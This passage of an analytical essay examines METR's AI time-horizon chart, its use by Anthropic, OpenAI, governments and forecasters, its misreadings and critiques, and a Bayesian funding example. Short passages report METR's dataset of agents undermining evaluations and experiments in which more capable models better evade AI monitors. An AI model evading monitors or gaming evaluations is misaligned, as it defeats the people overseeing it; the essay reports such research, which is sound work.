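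A decision based on expectations is also harder to check. Anthropic hasn't said publicly which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

Under its policy, Anthropic plans at the threshold to record all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the records for dangerous behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models pursue the goals it intends. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In early November it was also considering changing the policy to keep humans in control of developing new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

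In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz doubts that thresholds constrain companies much. If a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects its developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He has some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a week before the date as of which the company assessed its models.

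In November, though, Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have waited for more data. It did so in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Two days later, the company was still evaluating the implications, so the declaration alone counts as a revision, not a reallocation.

### A delayed model and reassigned staff

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describes changes to staff and schedules that followed on 30 November. Anthropic moved the start of its next advanced model's pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) from November to January. Dozens of technical employees had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to join them. The company also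 planned to try a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it to help improve later ones.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay, neither of them a measured trend: protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improving its alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no security incident had caused the delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) does appeal to speed in general. He writes that "now everything is happening faster" and that the industry needs to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. The order of events also suggests some influence. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like an employee's) but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry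 did. Within five weeks, METR published its study, and Anthropic declared its threshold met and delayed a model on its own.

Judging from that sequence, a belief that progress had sped up probably helped to motivate the delay, and measurements probably strengthened that belief. But no published reasoning connects a particular growth rate to a delay of six weeks rather than three weeks or six months.

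The link is better documented for an earlier decision. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat that the company began the process leading to METR's study "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate". Anthropic then gave METR a lot of staff time. An expected trend therefore led the company to commit people, though to measure the trend more closely rather than to slow it. Criticism may also have contributed. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

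Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making automated AI research the core of the business plan, since the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. An investor could therefore treat a measurement showing acceleration as a reason to buy shares, even though it is also a warning sign for Anthropic.

Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. How much this would slow development depends on how often companies produce new models. If a company produced a generation every four months and each depended completely on the one before, Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and the proposed law would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older models during the wait.

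### OpenAI's goals and its proposed measure

OpenAI expresses its research goals in a unit much like METR's. It defined its "automated research intern" by the number of days a skilled researcher would need for a task, and it used records of its agents' work to report their progress. The measurement tracked progress towards an existing goal rather than changing the goal.

At around the time of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI also published the perplexity of its base models over several years and suggested that this figure could help to pace the development of the most advanced AI, as Mowshowitz reports. A base model is a model after pretraining and before any further training. Its perplexity measures how badly it predicts a text:

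perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model has a lower figure.

Perplexity avoids several problems with time horizons. Nobody has to pay professionals to attempt month-long tasks, and an agent can't cheat by exploiting a flaw in a scoring program. But perplexity scores are comparable only if every model predicts the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, and a model that saw the text in training will look better than it is.

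The bigger drawback is that a base model's perplexity doesn't reflect any later training. Reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining, is a likely cause of the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. A developer could therefore hold perplexity constant and still build much more capable agents, so pacing by perplexity would limit only the progress that comes from pretraining. OpenAI suggests using a measurement in policy, but its suggestion isn't evidence that a measurement has changed its own plans.

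### Governments

The trend reaches policymakers partly through the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. Fox calls METR's chart a key reference for the report and adds that the 2026 edition found that AI capabilities are progressing faster than people's ability to track them. The citation shows that the people who advise governments know about the chart, but it doesn't show that a government has acted on it.

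In his explainer for policymakers, Fox advised them to watch the slope of the chart more than the latest point. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months, he expects AI to manage a week-long task in 2028, a month-long task in 2029 and a year-long task in 2031. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, those dates fit if tasks are measured in calendar time, with 168 hours in a week and about 730 in a month. In working time, with 167 hours in a month, the same growth rate gives 2027, 2028 and 2030. An official who takes a month-long task to mean a month of someone's work would therefore plan for a date about 15 months too late.

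METR published MALT, a dataset of examples of AI agents behaving in ways that undermine evaluations. According to METR's 2025 progress report, the UK's AI Security Institute used these examples to test how reliably different monitoring systems catch such behaviour. This is stronger evidence that the institute uses METR's work than a mention in a report would be, but the data concerned cheating and similar behaviour, not the trend in time horizons.

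In the United States, people who fear losing control of AI and people who fear losing a race with China can both cite evidence of rapid progress, such as a short doubling time, to support their policies. Amodei treats rapid progress as a reason for compulsory testing. InfoCom reports that President Trump has instead cited the danger of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules and has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress.

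Others want measures that depend little on when dangerous AI arrives. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A forecast could make such a ban seem more urgent, but the case for a permanent ban is much the same whether dangerous AI is two years away or ten.

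Amodei's proposal would give evaluations far more power. Under one of his five principles, authorities could block the training or use of a model if tests showed that its capabilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Regulators would need to measure safeguards as well as capabilities, and that work is at an early stage. METR's 2025 report describes preliminary experiments on whether one AI model can catch another secretly doing something other than its assigned task. Models with longer time horizons were better at both monitoring and evading monitors, so regulators can't determine from time horizons alone whether monitoring is keeping up with evasion.

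Governments also lack some of the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic so that legislators can read METR's full report instead of the redacted version available to everyone.

None of these cases shows a government changing a law, a budget or a deadline because of the time-horizon trend. The evidence shows only that the trend has been cited.

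### When the view comes before the chart

METR's chart and *AI 2027* appeared within weeks of each other in the spring of 2025, and both suggested very fast progress. Kokotajlo told a reader that the chart had not shaped the scenario or its dates, because he and his co-authors had formed their views on timing and mostly finished writing before METR published it. The reader recalled that Kokotajlo had recently moved his median date for AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) from 2027 to 2028 after seeing two new models, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5.

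In the same exchange, Kokotajlo noted that new results were already above METR's exponential trend, which supported the superexponential growth that his group had thought likely enough to include in its forecast. By December 2025, the group was using METR's horizons as an input to its AI Futures Model, so the chart did influence its later forecasts, though not the one people most often associate with the chart.

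Kokotajlo also said that he would wait until the summer of 2025 and shorten his timelines if the trend was clearly accelerating. Horizons did keep growing faster than the long-run trend. Yet by December he had lengthened his timelines, largely because the group had corrected and extended its simulation. His median for the Automated Coder, a milestone that AI would probably reach before AGI, was around 2030.

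A funder can sincerely cite the chart even if it didn't change the funder's decision. The foundation described earlier should choose the one-year project when the chance of having five more years is less than a third of the chance of having one more. Suppose it gives one more year a 90% chance, which puts the threshold at 30%. If it gives five more years a 25% chance before seeing the chart, it already prefers the one-year project. After seeing the chart, it lowers that estimate to 15%, and the staff cite the chart in the board paper, but the foundation funds the same project it would have funded anyway. If the chart had instead led it to lower its estimate from 35% to 25%, the decision would have changed.

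The grant announcement could read the same in both cases, so an outsider can tell them apart only if the foundation recorded its probabilities beforehand. The chart might still matter in the first case, for example by persuading a doubtful board member or making the staff more confident, but it wouldn't have redirected any money.

Selective citation is harder to detect. Someone who expects rapid progress can present a steep trend in METR's chart as decisive and dismiss a flat one as the product of a narrow set of programming tasks. A sceptic can do the reverse, so both can interpret whatever METR measures as support for the view they already held.

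## Misreadings of the time-horizon chart and the decisions they distort

People can misread METR's chart even when they aren't using it to argue for anything. In a January 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, listed the mistakes he often saw. He stood by the core results, but he thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. Some of these mistakes make AI look closer to replacing people than it is, and others further away.

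### Hours of human work and hours on the clock

Kwa defines a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It is a misreading to think that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours before it needs help. "Serial" rules out work that people could easily share. METR explains on its tracker that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

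The mistake matters when a company decides how often a person should check on an agent. Suppose the agent works four times as fast as a person. A security team underestimates the agent if it checks only every 12 hours because it believes the agent can't keep going for longer. The agent may have done 48 hours' worth of human work since the last check. An investor who hears that an agent ran unattended for 30 hours and concludes that it has a 30-hour horizon makes the reverse mistake, because the agent may have spent that time on hundreds of short tasks.

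### Delegating everything shorter than the horizon

A two-hour horizon means that an agent fails half the time on two-hour tasks, but a manager might take it to mean that the agent can handle every shorter task. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. On the flatter of the two success curves shown earlier, a model with a 12-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks that take about a minute.

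A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% time horizon doesn't mean even odds on each task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Retrying helps less when an agent fails the same tasks every time. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would solve 87.5% of the tasks. In METR's split, the agent always solves a third of the tasks, always fails a third, and has mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed tasks, three attempts solve only 62.5% of all the tasks. The manager would do better to find out which kinds of task the agent always fails.

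Treating the time horizon as the length of the longest task that can be delegated to AI generally makes AI look closer to replacing staff than it is. It can also have the opposite effect if a company refuses to try an agent on longer tasks whose results are easy to check.

### Doubled horizons and halved workforces

The British radio station Coast FM told its readers in February 2026 that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. An employer who believed this might plan to halve a team each time the horizon doubled.

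Kwa says that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an AI needs human help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. For example, a team might spend 20 hours a week on 20 interventions. If a model with twice the horizon needs only ten interventions, but each takes an hour and a half, the team still spends 15 hours a week, a quarter less than before.

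The share of a job that falls within the horizon depends on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. Suppose a job's tasks range from one minute to 1,000 hours, with equally many tasks in each doubling of length. A 12-hour horizon covers 60% of the tasks but only 1.2% of the working hours, because the longest tasks take up nearly all the time. Doubling the horizon raises those figures to 66% and 2.4%. Employers will therefore think the job is mostly automated if they count tasks, but barely automated if they count hours. Either way, they would be wrong to treat the covered tasks as automated, since the model still fails at many of them.

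Kwa says that to calculate how much faster people work, researchers would need to record how long those people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and programming by hand. He suggests using screen recordings or logs from coding tools.

### Small leads between models

News of a new record can lead people to rank the companies. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". An investor might move money from one company to the other because the second company's new model has a time horizon 20% longer than its rival's.

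A model that scores 20% higher than another is the better one only about 64% of the time, assuming independent errors of the usual size, a factor of two in each direction. Testing both models on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more reliable, but not enough to justify moving much money. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

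A small difference in test scores can produce a large gap in time horizon. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the tasks and GPT-5 scored 70%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice as long.

This mistake mainly exaggerates the lead of whoever holds the record, and does not consistently make AI look nearer or further away. The chart can also mislead a government that uses it to judge whether its country is ahead because, as METR says, the published results are not a complete record of the most capable models.

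### Software and other work

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis object to a social media prediction that within 12 months AI would handle most messy intellectual tasks that take over an hour. They ask where songwriting would go on METR's chart, given that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

Reading a software time horizon as a result for all work can also distort forecasts about office jobs. In its original announcement, METR said that AI agents couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. A labour ministry that applied a 12-hour software horizon to all office work might expect assistants who book travel and file expenses to lose their jobs first, because each of those tasks takes less than an hour. But much of that work is done through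 on-screen interfaces, where METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. If the same ratio applied, the 12-hour horizon would fall to between 7 and 18 minutes.

This misreading makes AI look closer to doing the work of most occupations than it is. It has the opposite effect for a few tasks, such as finding a passage in a huge archive. A model can do that within minutes, while a person would need days.

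### A suite that has run out of hard tasks

Scores on most benchmarks level off once models have nearly mastered them. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects. The leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and they can't go much higher without cheating because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Someone who mistook the flat scores for a halt in progress would think advanced AI was further off than it is.

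METR's estimates can instead jump when a model nears the limit of what the task suite can measure. After Claude Opus 4.6, Lee wrote that nobody knew whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. A developer that took such a jump at face value might cut its safety testing short to keep up with a rival.

Readers can also misread a gap in METR's chart as a plateau in AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October 2026, note that the series of points ended with Claude Mythos in May. METR publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable. A foundation that mistook the gap for a plateau might have chosen the five-year research project from the earlier example when it should have considered the one-year project.

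### How the caveats disappear

The wording became less precise as the result spread. The summary on METR's website, which Witkin quotes, proposes measuring "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", but omits the 50% success rate and the field of work. Coast FM later described the result as AI as a whole getting twice as good.

Marcus and Davis praise the technical paper as largely responsible but say that METR's blog and tweets dropped its qualifications. That criticism is only partly fair to the blog post. Its opening summary is too broad, but the post also includes the remark about executive assistance and says it is unclear how the rapid gains correspond to real-world impact. A reader who saw only the summary, or a screenshot of the chart, would have missed both qualifications.

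An MIT Technology Review article by Grace Huckins called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). The journalist Derek Thompson quotes a passage of Huckins' reporting in which Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff says there are "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph". Thompson also spoke to METR employees and listed myths about the graph. He concludes that AI will probably be more chaotic than sceptics believe and have less economic impact than most enthusiasts predict.

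METR now addresses several of the misreadings directly below the chart on its tracker, but this does little for people who see the chart on social media, where, as Witkin complains, users have repeatedly posted screenshots of it.

### Whether the chart itself is at fault

Witkin thinks explaining the chart better wouldn't be enough. He argues in the newsletter Transformer that it "cannot be saved" because its tasks are unrealistic and its figures for how long those tasks take people are unsound.

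On realism, Witkin points to METR's own scores for how "messy" each task is, based on 16 features that make real work hard. In the original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks this should have been the headline result. METR acknowledges on its tracker that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. But a low success rate among the models of early 2025 doesn't show that progress on messy tasks is slow. The later records of real research work are better evidence of how fast that progress is.

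He first objects to METR's choice of people to supply the human times, whom it found mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR also paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses, so a slow worker could earn more on a task than a fast one. The fastest person on each task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. At $80 an hour and an average of four hours, the bonus would be $320. If four people were equally likely to win it, it would be worth an average of $80 to each, the same as one extra hour of work. Testers therefore had little financial reason to hurry unless they had another paid task waiting, which would let them keep earning the hourly rate after finishing.

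Witkin thinks the choice of testers distorts the growth rate of time horizons as well as their level. Experts might finish the long tasks much faster, which would compress the scale and mean that real progress is slower than the chart suggests.

He also cites evidence that points the other way, though he doesn't use it that way. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Subtracting that time would shorten the short tasks more than the long ones, which would widen the gap between them and make progress look faster. Witkin has good reasons to distrust the exact slope, but his evidence doesn't establish that it is too steep.

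He also worries that models have seen the answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks, which together make up 60%. METR keeps most of its current suite private, but other people can still publish solutions to private tasks, so METR's comparison of public and private tasks addresses only part of this concern.

METR did not comment on Witkin's arguments before Transformer published them. A reader argued in the comments that the chart clearly contains some information and that critics should predict exactly where its trend will fail to carry over.

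### Fourteen tasks and a tautology

*How to game the METR plot*, by shash42, praises the idea of measuring task length but argues that 14 tasks of one to four hours are far too few to support the conclusions people drew in 2025. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. According to shash42, there were probably only six such tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic may have avoided training on for safety reasons.

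A co-author of the paper agreed in the comments that the number and distribution of tasks were among the metric's main limitations. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. But in its February progress report, METR already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

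The post also suggests that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's S-shaped curve. shash42 reproduced the trend using only each model's overall success rate and a fixed slope. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied with a cruder curve that gave the same trend. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread roughly evenly over doublings of length while the models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate.

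The employee has the better argument. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curves are fitted without release dates, so the formula can't make later models look better than earlier ones. If developers had stopped improving their models, the chart would have gone flat.

### Arbitrary hours

Marcus and Davis also object to the vertical axis. They argue that one could assemble two reasonable sets of questions, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. The time horizons from the two sets would differ by a factor of 40, or more than five doublings.

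That objection is sound when someone says GPT-4 "has" a four-minute horizon without mentioning the tasks. It is weaker against the trend, because METR gives successive models the same tasks. The two also warned that the trend might not extend beyond software. Their warning led to a useful test, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed widely in length.

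METR had to estimate horizons from overall success rates where results for individual tasks weren't available. On its own suite, these estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two, but METR recommended using data on individual tasks where possible. The benchmarks still had answers that could be marked right or wrong, so the study couldn't settle what happens in work that depends on judgment.

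*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the chart may understate AI's abilities. People fail long tasks too, so requiring a fixed 50% or 80% success rate may hold AI to a higher standard than people. The post instead uses the longest task length at which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The trend suggested that AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

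Part of that speed may come from how the new measure is defined, as the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one. If the two curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing a long way. A human curve about 72% as steep as the model's would shorten a 6.8-month doubling time to 1.9 months, even if AI improved no faster. The comparison also counts people who gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty as failures, which makes humans look less reliable and AI look closer to matching them.

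### Training for the test and selling the result

Developers have a reason to improve their scores on a well-known measure. METR's task descriptions are public, and shash42 notes that a developer could generate similar exercises or buy them from a data supplier. Kwa acknowledges that any task a computer can grade can also serve as a training exercise, so METR would have to write tasks more realistic than the developers' own to avoid overestimating real-world performance.

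There is good evidence that developers train heavily on checkable work and concentrate on programming, but only suspicion that any of them trains specifically to raise its METR score. Marcus and Davis think developers have probably created extra training data aimed at software benchmarks, while shash42 explicitly doesn't accuse developers of targeting METR's chart, since they have commercial reasons to improve at the same tasks.

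What the model learned matters more to a planner than the motive. If it memorised answers, its score is wrong, and a comparison with private tasks may reveal this. If it practised the types of task in the suite, it can do well on private tasks but still fail at slightly different work. Only unfamiliar kinds of task would expose this weakness. The more open-ended tests that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 go some way towards providing such tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations but said that much more work was needed.

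The chart is also useful for promoting investment in AI. The Indian Express describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, and suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. Nguyen and Fithian write more cautiously that it has "presumably" convinced many people of AI's future investment returns. Shash42 suspects from anecdotes that it has influenced large investments, but admits to never having been in a boardroom where that happened.

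The Star reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because they believe AI might eventually replace whole departments. That belief could come from the chart, from trying the products or from a competitor's announcement, so the chart's effect on corporate spending is plausible but unproven.

People who want AI development to slow down also use the chart. Nguyen and Fithian say it helped build support for a slowdown before the summer of 2026, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Investors and campaigners can therefore both benefit from the steepest reading of the chart, so they have little reason to correct each other.

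If investors do respond to the chart, their money may help sustain the trend by funding the computing power that produces the next record. A forecaster who extended the line would then be right for as long as investors kept funding it, but could not tell from the fit to past points when they might stop.

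## How much weight a plan should give to an evaluation trend

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two research projects, and the better choice depends on whether AI takes over AI research within two years. Quick research is worth 10 if it does and 4 if it doesn't. Slow research is worth 0 if it does, because the results arrive too late, and 12 if it doesn't. These numbers are illustrative, but the foundation can use them to work out how much weight to give a chart like METR's.

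If p is the foundation's probability that automation comes within two years, the expected value of quick research is 10p + 4(1 − p) and that of slow research is 12(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 4/9, or about 44%. The foundation starts at 35%, where slow research is worth 7.8 and quick research 6.1, so it plans to fund the slow project.

A new measurement matters to this plan only if it could move p past 44%. Even a model that doubles the record time horizon may not change the foundation's choice.

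### How strongly a fast trend points to early automation

Suppose METR now reports a fast trend. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of early automation:

new odds = old odds × P(fast trend if automation is early) / P(fast trend if automation is late).

Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio. A probability of 35% means odds of 35 to 65, or 0.54. If a fast trend has a probability of 80% when automation is early and 40% when it is late, the ratio is 2. The odds double to 1.08, which raises p to 52%. Quick research is now worth 7.1 and slow research 5.8, so the foundation should switch to quick research.

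But benchmark scores can also rise quickly for reasons that have little to do with automating research. If those reasons make a fast trend 60% likely even when automation is late, the ratio is only 1.33, p rises to 42%, and slow research stays ahead, 7.0 to 6.5. Given the same chart, the foundation should switch only if it thinks a fast trend would be less than 54% likely if automation comes late.

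Several reasons support putting that figure fairly high. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check, and Newsroom America reports that METR's November results kept growing exponentially on such tasks while models remained weaker at judgment. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a tenfold gain is unusually easy in the range from 3 to 30 minutes, which part of METR's trend passes through. Marcus attributes much of the progress of early 2026 to conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers. If he is right, the trend could slow once developers have added the most useful tools.

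METR's study of Anthropic raises the same issue. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) considers computing power for experiments a likely driver of the company's acceleration. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but became less comfortable with that position as he thought about it. According to Infobae, METR warned that the easily verified tasks in its index could exaggerate the improvement, but that further automation of research could make its estimate too low.

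Even a clear trend can be weak evidence about the future. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fits several curves to METR's results. Most of them eventually pass any time horizon, including one of 125 years, while a curve that levels off almost never reaches one month. If two of these curves fit the results equally well, the results don't change the odds between them, even though the curves imply very different futures.

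The foundation can also calculate what a measurement is worth before anyone makes it. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, it would fund quick research if it saw a fast trend, which it expects 54% of the time, and slow research otherwise. Choosing this way raises the expected value of its decision from 7.8 to 8.5, so the measurement is worth about 0.7. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the foundation would choose slow research whatever METR found, so even an accurate measurement would be worth nothing to this decision.

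### Counting the same evidence twice

The foundation had reached 42% after seeing METR's trend. It then receives a second forecast, from a simulation that uses the same trend as an input and predicts early automation. If the foundation treats this forecast as new evidence of the same strength, it multiplies the odds by 1.33 again, reaches 49% and switches to quick research.

That switch is a mistake, because the simulation would have produced the same prediction from this trend whether automation was coming early or late. The second likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and p should stay at 42%. Switching lowers the foundation's expected value by about 0.5.

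Most real forecasts add some new information, so the correct ratio is usually a little above 1. The foundation needs to estimate how likely the second forecast was in each world, given the first. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, p rises to 43%, still just short of the threshold. If the second source had entirely separate data and the original ratio of 1.33, p would rise to 49% and the foundation should switch.

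Many of the best-known forecasts share data, assumptions or both:

- The April 2026 forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues takes METR's TH1.1 horizons as a direct input.
- The August forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses those horizons for one of its three methods. Its authors give the most weight to coding uplift, for which Kokotajlo took his lower bound from another METR study.
- The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues relies more on METR's study of Anthropic than on any other source. This is different data from the horizons, but the same organisation interpreted it.
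- Cotra's warnings about superintelligence in November rest on the same study. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, also treats new predictions by Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as a prominent reaction to it.
- Kwa's simpler calculation doesn't use time horizons, but METR describes it as based on the AI Futures Model.
- Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours starts from Anthropic's internal index. To turn index points into hours, he presumably relied on models that METR had tested.

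Naam includes the original *AI 2027* scenario among famous forecasts that often build on METR's concept and data, but Kokotajlo says he and his co-authors had settled their dates before they saw METR's chart.

The forecasters also influence one another directly. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt on the doubling time of uplift, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A reader of the April forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues first placed his own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then decided on reflection that they were close to Lifland's. Mother Jones describes the people who raise these alarms as a small world. Five worried forecasters in this group therefore provide much less evidence than five who worked separately, although this doesn't make their forecasts wrong.

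Repeated analysis of METR's results causes a similar problem. METR released its data and code so that others could replicate the work, and several people have. When they get the same trend, a planner can be more confident that METR calculated it correctly, but the evidence still comes from only one set of test runs.

Averaging forecasts that agree does not raise the estimate. The AI Futures Project takes a weighted average of its three methods, and the average of two forecasts of 42% is still 42%. A planner goes wrong by treating the agreement as extra proof. Kokotajlo did this to a small extent in August, when his three methods, which share a simulation, gave similar dates. He also noted that the pace of events compared with *AI 2027* pointed to much the same time, but the group's February grading of the scenario had included time horizons.

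For evidence with less overlap, a planner could look at the records of real tasks from OpenAI and Google, or at what customers pay for AI. The real-task records are especially useful because their results differed from those of METR's tests at 80% success.

### How far people would rely on the trend

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged flaws in METR's trend but called it "the best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting when AI will automate coding. That claim doesn't cover research as a whole, and the best available evidence can still be weak, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. By August, the group preferred uplift and was writing about the "huge weaknesses" of forecasts that use time horizons.

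METR's researchers are more confident about the trend's past than about its future. David Rein told AXRP that the trend of the past five years was "extremely robust", but that there were "big questions" about how well it would continue. In his January note for METR, Kwa stands by a doubling time of six to seven months and by the projection that horizons will reach one working month in 2030. He is much more cautious about what a horizon of months or years would mean. His colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out that if METR consistently misjudges the length of long tasks, it could also be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

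Cunningham's point is the important one for the foundation. METR's staff are most confident about the slow long-run trend, which would be unsurprising whether automation came early or late. The faster recent pace is stronger evidence for early automation, but it relies on the tasks whose lengths METR is least sure of.

Witkin thinks we learn "almost nothing" from METR's benchmark about whether AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce or endanger humanity. In the foundation's terms, he is claiming a likelihood ratio very close to 1. *How to game the METR plot* objects more narrowly that 14 tasks are too few to justify large changes to timelines or research priorities. Results from so few tasks are noisy, and a lucky run of scores can produce a fast trend in either world, which brings the two probabilities in the ratio closer together.

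A commenter on the same post was dismayed that people make dramatic revisions in response to results that usually deserve "1-few bits" of surprise. A result carries one bit of surprise if it had a 50% chance of happening. If a fast trend had a 50% chance even with late automation, seeing one can at most double the odds of early automation, because the trend's probability with early automation can't exceed 100%.

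Doubling the odds is enough for a foundation that starts at 35%, since it brings p to 52%. A foundation that starts at 10% would need a likelihood ratio of 7.2, or nearly three bits of evidence, to reach 44%. Somebody can therefore agree with the commenter that each new result is weak evidence and still be right to move a grant because of one, but only if they were already close to changing their mind.

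For the fast trend in time horizons alone, a likelihood ratio between 1.3 and 2 in favor of early automation seems reasonable. The pace increased in 2024, when AI was too weak to do much research, so fast growth doesn't require automation to be close. But automation can come early only if growth continues, and it has continued.

Tadepalli's main objection is that accelerating research at Anthropic is evidence that AI may soon automate AI research, but not evidence about whether automated research would quickly lead to superintelligence. People with late forecasts often doubt that second step, for example because AI would still need data from fields outside AI research. Suppose the foundation's projects are about superintelligence, and it gives the second step a 50% chance of following within the two years. A rise from 35% to 52% in the chance of automated research then raises the chance of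 superintelligence from 17.5% to 26%, and slow research remains the better choice.

### Dividing the money

The example so far has assumed that each project needs the whole budget. If the foundation can divide its money and each extra dollar achieves as much as the last, it should still put everything into whichever project has the higher expected value. But the first dollars often go to the best researchers and the most promising ideas, so later dollars achieve less.

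Suppose a project's value grows with the square root of its share of the budget. A quarter of the money then buys half the full value. With A for the expected value of quick research at full funding and B for that of slow research, the best share for quick research is A²/(A² + B²). The results for the example are as follows:

| Probability of early automation | Best single project | Best share for quick research |
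|---|---|---|
| 35% (before the trend) | Slow | 38% |
| 42% (likelihood ratio of 1.33) | Slow | 46% |
| 49% (same evidence counted twice) | Quick | 56% |
| 52% (likelihood ratio of 2) | Quick | 60% |

Splitting the budget makes the foundation's mistakes less harmful. If it counts the evidence twice, it moves a tenth of the budget instead of all of it, and loses less than 0.05 in expected value instead of about 0.5. The trend also matters at every probability, because even a small revision moves some money.

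Splitting the money between two projects works only if both can run on a smaller budget. A slow project that has to equip a laboratory and pay a team for five years may produce nothing on half its budget. In that case, splitting the money could be worse than fully funding either project.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

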